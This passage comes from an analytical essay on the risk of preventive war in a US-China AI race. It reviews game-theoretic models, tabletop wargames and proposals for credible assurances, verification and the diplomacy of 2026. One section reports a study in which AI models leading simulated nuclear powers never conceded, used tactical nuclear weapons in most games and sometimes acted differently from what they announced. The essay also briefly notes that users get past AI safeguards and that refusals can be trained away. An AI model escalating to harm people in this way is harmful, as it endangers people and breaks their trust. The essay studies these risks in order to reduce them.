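Neither country can attack the other in this model, and war appears only as one of the dangers included in c. The loser always gains something, since B is positive. With the numbers above and a cost of 1, a trailing state with a 10% chance of winning would expect 1.8. If losing meant subjugation, worth −10, the same state would expect −9 and might prefer to attack even if it expected heavy losses. The model is useful for studying why states race, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a losing state is to use force.

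*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks in its game-theoretic model of the United States and China. The two countries would have the most economic growth if both cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, repeated rounds, and possible pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The prospects for cooperation improve only when the model includes growing risks to both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

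Repeated rounds make matters worse in Root's model but can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so the results depend heavily on each modeller's assumptions. An equilibrium of mutual sabotage describes what the players would do if they had exactly the payoffs the modeller gave them, so it does not give the odds of sabotage.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. If both states fear losing control enough, both pause. If they fear it somewhat less, the leading state may pause while the trailing state keeps racing because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A leading state that slowed down to calm its rival could therefore tempt the rival to speed up. But the trailing state has no option to attack, so this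 model too can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

### People playing the race

Human players have quite often used force against a winning rival. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and tried to develop "radically transformative AI". Companies usually sided with their own governments, and spies stole models or algorithms in most games.

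In these games, races often ended with the losing bloc taking military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes also used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. After running the games for four years, the facilitators had become much more worried that fear over AI could lead to a direct military conflict.

In these games the losing side tended to attack, whereas Burdette and Demelash expect a state defending a monopoly to be more likely to attack. The game's design may explain the difference. Its players knew that transformative AI was possible and that the game was nearly over, while a real government would doubt that such AI was possible and would have to plan for the years afterwards.

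The evidence is also somewhat weak, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the memories of three facilitators, who may have remembered games with dramatic endings more easily. They do not report what share of games ended in military action. The exercise was partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may have affected how they played. Rival teams also often reached transformative AI at about the same time, which left no single winner to attack.

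RAND has run exercises in which participants act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In one, they had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a central need was to work out who was responsible. In another, about a Chinese push for AGI, players who believed in a first-mover advantage were more aggressive, which supports the idea that beliefs about AI affect decisions about using force. But the players did not have to decide what a trailing China would do.

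### AI systems playing a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

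No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, in about 7% of choices. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a random accident in the game made an attack by GPT-5.2 more extreme. After one side used or threatened nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

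But losing did not always make a model escalate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In one such game against itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, and won six of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign on the last turn.

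The contrast suggests that a fixed date for defeat might matter more than the size of the disadvantage. Japan's leaders faced such a date in 1941 as their oil reserve shrank, and a state falling behind in AI might face one if there were an intelligence explosion. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, some about regime survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

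The rules also rewarded escalation, whereas a real government could not count on a threat to gain it territory. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a lead of five points won the game. In a 12-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

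Payne also reports that the models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game about a shift in power. However, Claude's reasoning shows that its instructions included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this as evidence of a natural tendency towards preventive war.

### Would governments behave like the players?

Players in a simulated war do not face the destruction of a real one. Payne suggests that the AI models escalated readily partly because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. A single player can also make a decision that ministers, generals and sometimes a legislature could block in a real government. Payne describes an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and others in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.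 AI models may therefore be poor substitutes even for human players.

Other differences could make real governments more dangerous. A player who concedes does not risk prison or execution, so these games largely leave out the personal fears that can make a losing leader gamble. Training may also make some AI models more cautious than a ruler would be. Payne suspects this explains GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline but can't prove it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, so their portrayals of China's leaders deserve some doubt.

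The games probably exaggerate how often governments would use force. Intelligence Rising removed much of the doubt about whether AI would be transformative, and Payne's scoring favoured whichever side escalated further. The games are more useful for comparing conditions, such as a slow decline versus a deadline, than for estimating how often war would happen.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

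None of this work measures the actual probability of a preventive attack. In their conclusion, Burdette and Demelash call the risk of war low without giving a number, and Delaney's percentages are personal judgements. The results of the models and games depend on payoffs and rules that their designers chose.

Together, these sources give some support to the view that an attack is unlikely in general but much more likely if leaders expect a sudden and lasting defeat, think they must act by a certain date, and believe that force would work without leading to general war. They give much less guidance on whether the leading or the trailing state would strike first.

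This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. Burdette and Demelash build on the same theories of bargaining and preventive war that scholars developed from cases such as Germany in 1914. Payne's AI models were trained on human writing, including a large literature on Cold War strategy, so their output may repeat that literature's arguments without newly testing them.

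The low estimate could also go out of date quickly. Burdette and Demelash published their study in 2025, before the rapid progress of 2026 and before the American president said that "whoever wins AI wins". If leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe that, the risk of a preventive attack would rise even if they were wrong.

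## Could the leading state make acceptance safe?

A leading state could lower the risk of a preventive attack by convincing its rival that losing the AI race would be bearable. Assurances have made surrender and retreat easier before. Japan gave up in 1945 after the emperor decided to trust an ambiguous American answer about his throne, and Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO after hearing assurances about the alliance that were not written into any treaty. But Japan had already lost its war, and Gorbachev kept enough nuclear weapons to protect his country if he had misjudged the West. A state trailing in AI would have to give up a chance to fight in return for a promise it might later be unable to enforce.

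### A promise that comes due too late

The leading state has to keep its promise even after its rival loses the ability to hurt it. Patell and Guest, who have studied this difficulty most fully, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They divide the difficulty into two problems.

Penalties that deter the leading state today may do little to deter it later, a difficulty called the power shift problem. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt any government now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behaviour today is also weak evidence of how the leading state will behave later, because rivals can still punish it.

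The type shift problem is that the leading state's intentions can change. A president who sincerely means to leave China alone cannot guarantee that a successor will do the same, and might think differently once dominance is within reach. No official has held such power, so no one's past conduct shows how they would use it.

Patell and Guest turn the second problem into a condition. Suppose the trailing state fully believes the present government's promise, but sees a chance p that the government will have turned aggressive by the time it dominates. If the trailing state would lose c in a preventive war and V under an aggressive dominant state, it holds back only if p is no more than c/V. If the second loss would be five times as large as the first, it will tolerate at most a 20% chance that the government turns aggressive. That limit is hard to meet when the advantage might last for decades.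 If each new leader had a 5% chance of being aggressive, the chance that at least one of the next five would be is about 23%.

### Signals that an aggressive state would copy

A costly signal is an action that conveys a state's intent because a state with other intentions would find it too costly. Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek and ask which could show that a state means to hold back.

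Some invented numbers help explain their answer. Suppose a preventive war would do the leading state 3 units of harm. An aggressive government in that state would gain 10 units from dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The trailing state can't tell which kind of government it faces.

Sunk costs are costs that the leading state pays now, whatever it does later. A restrained government would pay up to 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 13, because avoiding the war also lets it go on to dominate its rival. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so paying shows only that the government wants to avoid being attacked. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later but don't distinguish the two types either, because an aggressive government would keep paying them until it was ready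 to dominate its rival.

Tying hands means arranging a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word. A penalty of 10 or more would hold even the aggressive government to its promise. The trailing state could then rely on the promise even though it still would not know which kind of government it faced.

A state usually commits itself by promising something publicly, so that voters and foreign governments will object if it breaks the promise. That penalty looks far too small here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and other countries could do little to a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a leading state would still lose something by becoming a tyrant when it could have prospered in peace, but they doubt this would be enough.

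Reducible costs work like a deposit that the leading state puts down at the start and recovers only if it keeps its commitments. This doesn't depend on anyone being willing to punish the state afterwards, but it works only if the state values recovering the deposit more than dominance.

The leading state could also make itself unable to trample its rivals, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacks the skills to design overwhelming weapons, or that refuses to design them no matter who asks. If rivals could be certain of this, they would no longer have to fear that the leading state would use its AI to trample them.

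The technical obstacles are severe. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. A model with no training in weapons could still make scientific discoveries that lead to them, and a harmless model could help build a dangerous successor. Developers might try to make each generation of AI pass the restriction on to the next, but then they would struggle to correct any mistake in it.

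### How strong would a guarantee have to be?

An imperfect guarantee can be enough. In the first case of the earlier worked example, the trailing state accepts if it can count on a share, s, of more than about 0.28 once its rival dominates.

Suppose the lagging state would keep half of what matters to it if the leading state honoured its promise, and nothing if the leading state broke it. The lagging state would then accept if it thought the promise had at least a 56% chance of holding. If subjugation were worse than keeping nothing, with a value of −0.2 instead of zero, that threshold would rise to 68%.

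Those figures assume that the trailing state is sure its rival will dominate. The table allows for doubt about this, and assumes that the two states would keep sharing everything equally if the rival never came to dominate. The middle column keeps the example's generous assumption that the leading state gives way on every issue until it dominates. The last column assumes, more realistically, that the leading state offers only an equal share until then.

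| Chance that the rival will dominate | Confidence needed in the promise, with total concessions today | Confidence needed, with an equal share today |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 67% |
| 75% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% | 22% | 33% |
| 25% | None | None |

The best argument for trying to make acceptance safe is that the trailing state may doubt that anyone can dominate. Patell and Guest think demonstrating restraint is very hard with a rival that is certain of what is coming, but much more feasible with one that has ordinary doubts. While those doubts last, a promise of restraint could keep the peace even if the trailing state thinks it will probably fail.

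The table also shows that as the leading state gets closer to dominance, its rival's doubts shrink, and an assurance that was good enough two years earlier stops working. The leading state would therefore have to keep strengthening its guarantees while it was gaining the power to ignore them.

### What a government could do now

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no new technology, though they expect each to be inadequate alone. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. An AI trained on such a document might refuse to help violate that sovereignty, in line with the United Nations Charter. But training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. The government could also order a version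 without the restriction. Patell and Guest propose that it audit any such versions, limit access to them and publish changes to the specification. These steps would make a change of policy easier to notice but would not prevent one.

The United States could also make it harder for a president to order a first strike, an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Presidents have often used limited force without asking Congress, and the Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes on Iran needed no congressional approval. Congress could insist on being consulted, or the government could adopt a policy against striking first.

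The wording of such rules would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so similar wording could miss it. Covert action is another gap, because the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. Even well-drafted rules would reassure Beijing only if it thought Congress would refuse to approve an attack, and a frightened or triumphant Congress might approve one.

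The United States could also appoint officials known for restraint and give more members of Congress access to secret weapons programmes. But foreign governments may know little about the officials. Announcing new rules for AI-designed weapons might alarm the people it was meant to reassure, because it could suggest that such weapons were close.

If China led, several of these measures would be weaker. Its legislature and courts do not act independently of the Communist Party, so a Chinese law against first strikes would bind the party's leaders only as long as they wished. China would have to rely more on arrangements that outsiders could enforce.

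### Hostages, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest describe some stronger arrangements, which they call speculative. They think the United States today would be very unlikely to accept the limits these would place on its sovereignty.

One way the leading state could try to make acceptance safe is to leave valuable property with a third party, which would keep it if the leading state attacked anyone. With an ordinary deposit, the leading state could behave until it got its money back and then attack. Computing hardware might avoid this problem because its owner can use it without taking it back. The United States, for example, could keep many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them.

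Nobody knows how many chips would be enough to restrain an aggressive government, and the number would probably be too large for Congress to accept. An attacker might also recapture the chips, though it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. The chips could also be destroyed for unrelated reasons. Iranian drones, for example, have hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. And the threat of losing the chips would weaken once AI had designed the weapons that gave the leading state its advantage, because the state would still have those weapons.

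In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can be used only in defence. Such a weapon would fire only after its sensors had confirmed an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop a rogue officer from using them, but these locks don't prevent a government from ordering an attack.

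Rivals would have to inspect the weapons to confirm that the locks were still in place, and check that no unlocked replacements existed. The shields would also have to make up much of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with everything else. Each side would have reason to try to fool the sensors. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A lock that depends only on a missile's location would be harder to fool than one that depends on who started a war.

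The leading state might instead accept an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cut power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked somewhat like this. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm, which an enemy might cause deliberately, would be far more dangerous with data centres than with sanctions, because it could disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

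### Averting an attack without winning trust

Reassurance is only one way to prevent an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the options into three strategies, which he calls "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward."

Protection means hiding, hardening or defending AI facilities, or having enough spare ones that losing a few would not matter. It doesn't depend on the rival's trust, but the state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point. Mueller's label also includes pre-emption, in which a government destroys its rival's means of attack first, though this could start the war it hoped to avoid.

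Retaliatory threats are cheaper because the United States and China already have the forces to carry them out. They are most believable against large, open attacks. A government can make threats to retaliate for smaller attacks more believable by drawing a clear red line, but its rival may then feel safe doing anything just short of it.

Rewards could include joint AI development, more openness, or a share in the benefits. Mueller thinks they work best when they continue only as long as both sides keep their commitments, because either side can then respond to a breach by stopping. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will believe actions over words. For now, he expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between the United States and China.

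These strategies can undermine one another. For example, some analysts would leave data centres exposed to reassure rivals, which rules out burying them. Mueller therefore favours steps that do little harm to the other strategies, such as adding spare capacity and finding better ways to identify an attacker. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, though he admits that companies seeking investment have reason to exaggerate it and have more influence than the government on this subject.

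Mazarr combines several of these ideas in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, show restraint in using new AI capabilities, and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents.

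Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's strategy. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on secure second strikes, and he wants an equivalent for AI. A promise not to attack AI programmes would be most useful to a trailing state that was catching up and feared that the leader would strike to keep its monopoly. It would be less useful to one that feared what the leader would do after winning. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. His strategy also relies on AI progress being gradual enough for both to stay roughly level, so it would help less if one pulled far ahead.

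Frelinger and Mueller propose a Rideout strategy, in which the United States would give priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and keep as many options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The idea is also useful to a trailing state, which can make its own networks and forces more resilient without having to believe anything its rival says.

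The worked example shows how far resilience can replace trust. In its first case, an attack is certain to stop the power shift. If the leading state spread out its data centres until an attack had less than a 50% chance of working, the trailing state would accept the shift even if it expected to end up with nothing. If it expected something worse than nothing, the chance would have to fall below about 39%. But a trailing state that accepts because an attack is too likely to fail is still frightened. It might add warheads or put its missiles on launch on warning, and it would attack if it later found a method that worked.

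### Preventing a decisive gap

The leading state would need to make fewer promises about its future conduct if it never gained a decisive advantage. It could try to preserve a rough balance by sharing chips or models, or by limiting its own lead. One proposal would build controls into AI chips to restrict how their owners use them, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop. A balance would leave the trailing state able to punish a broken promise. But it would require the leading state to help a rival it distrusts, and two evenly matched rivals might race harder and take more risks.

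Sharing the benefits of AI demands less. A leading state that used AI to cure diseases could offer the cures to everyone, and Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats should draw attention to such gains. This would raise s a little. But medicines would not satisfy a government that feared for its survival, and its rival could cut off the supply. Rulers who feared subversion might refuse to depend on foreign AI at all. Mueller raises the possibility that the United States could develop AI jointly with its allies. Even without taking part, China might feel safer if it expected the allies to restrain Washington.

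The two sides could also agree to halt before superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman would prefer. A halt has a large advantage over a promise of restraint, because each government would have to keep its word while the other could still punish it. But each side would need to be able to detect secret work, because a government that cheated successfully could gain the advantage the halt was meant to prevent.

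### What inspectors could check

To trust an American foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knew about could not or would not help the United States trample it, and that no other powerful systems existed. Such negative claims are hard to verify, as Patell and Guest note, citing *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and co-authors, 2025). Inspectors might test a model for months and find nothing alarming, but the developer could retrain it the day after they left. To rule out secret models, inspectors might have to track much of the country's computing power. The paper also discusses keeping chips in another country as a way to support international agreements.

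In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, so an inspector would need to see a great deal to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who saw that much would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it has a narrow range of uses, so a visitor to a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks and aircraft.

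Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI in general. In their "AI cartel", leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must use separate hardware, carry a technical marker or run on isolated networks. They point out that long-range missiles and space rockets were once deployed in much the same way. By the 1970s, the two were easy to tell apart because the superpowers had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while civilian rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel.

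A cartel could help with drones and missiles, but it would do much less about a decisive advantage. A trailing state would most fear a general model, which a company might build to write software but which could also design weapons. A marker on the finished weapon would come too late. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so they do not address the case where one state is far ahead.

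Their argument is strongest against inspecting what AI systems do. A limit on what the systems do would be more precise than a limit on the number of chips in very large data centres, but inspectors probably could not check it. They could check a chip limit less intrusively, by counting chips without reading anybody's code. However, a chip limit would be easier to evade as algorithms improved.

### The failure of the Baruch Plan

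The United States has tried before to negotiate away a frightening technological lead. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and all the dangerous steps in making atomic energy, leaving countries to run only the safer activities. It also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a lasting lead by seizing those on its own soil. Holding chips abroad as a hostage relies on a similar idea.

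Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite sequence on behalf of the Soviet Union. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. In December, the United Nations commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take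 effect without Soviet consent.

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme. Baruch was asking the trailing state to trust a promise that the leading state would only have to keep later, which is the same difficulty Patell and Guest describe.

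A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin wanted his own bomb and expected to have one within a few years, so he had little reason to accept permanent foreign control. A trailing state that saw no prospect of catching up in AI might be more interested, but it would still care which side had to open its laboratories first. The leading state could reduce this problem by taking the first step itself and by keeping each exchange small enough that cheating would gain little.

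### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Diplomacy so far has been much more modest. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China could presumably hope to learn the same about the United States, so each has a reason to be guarded.

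Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Trump then received Xi Jinping in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the American statement uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by or in November.

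It isn't clear whether that exchange has happened. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had announced no separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but that was a leaders' meeting, not a working session between officials. The phrase "next exchange" suggests both governments count the September talks as a first meeting.

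The incident channel is meant to let either government warn the other promptly, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network without orders, for example, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning. A government could also describe an attack it had ordered as an accident, so the channel will help most if the two sides already have some way to check each other's explanations.

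On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But this is Bessent's account, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

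If both governments keep to the understanding, it should make a war started by a malfunctioning machine less likely. It would not restrain a leader who deliberately used AI to subjugate a rival, because that leader would be the human giving approval. One person's approval also would not replace the check that thousands of German sailors provided in 1918.

American chip policy was moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Both policies may have good reasons behind them, but a Chinese official who followed Mueller's rule of believing actions over words would conclude that Washington still meant to widen the gap.

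Patell and Guest think a government can give private diplomatic assurances without meaning them, but they also think repeated meetings can show whether its aims are changing and give both sides a place to negotiate more binding commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami where, according to AsiaOne, they have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on how far ahead in AI either may get, or said what it would do with a decisive lead.
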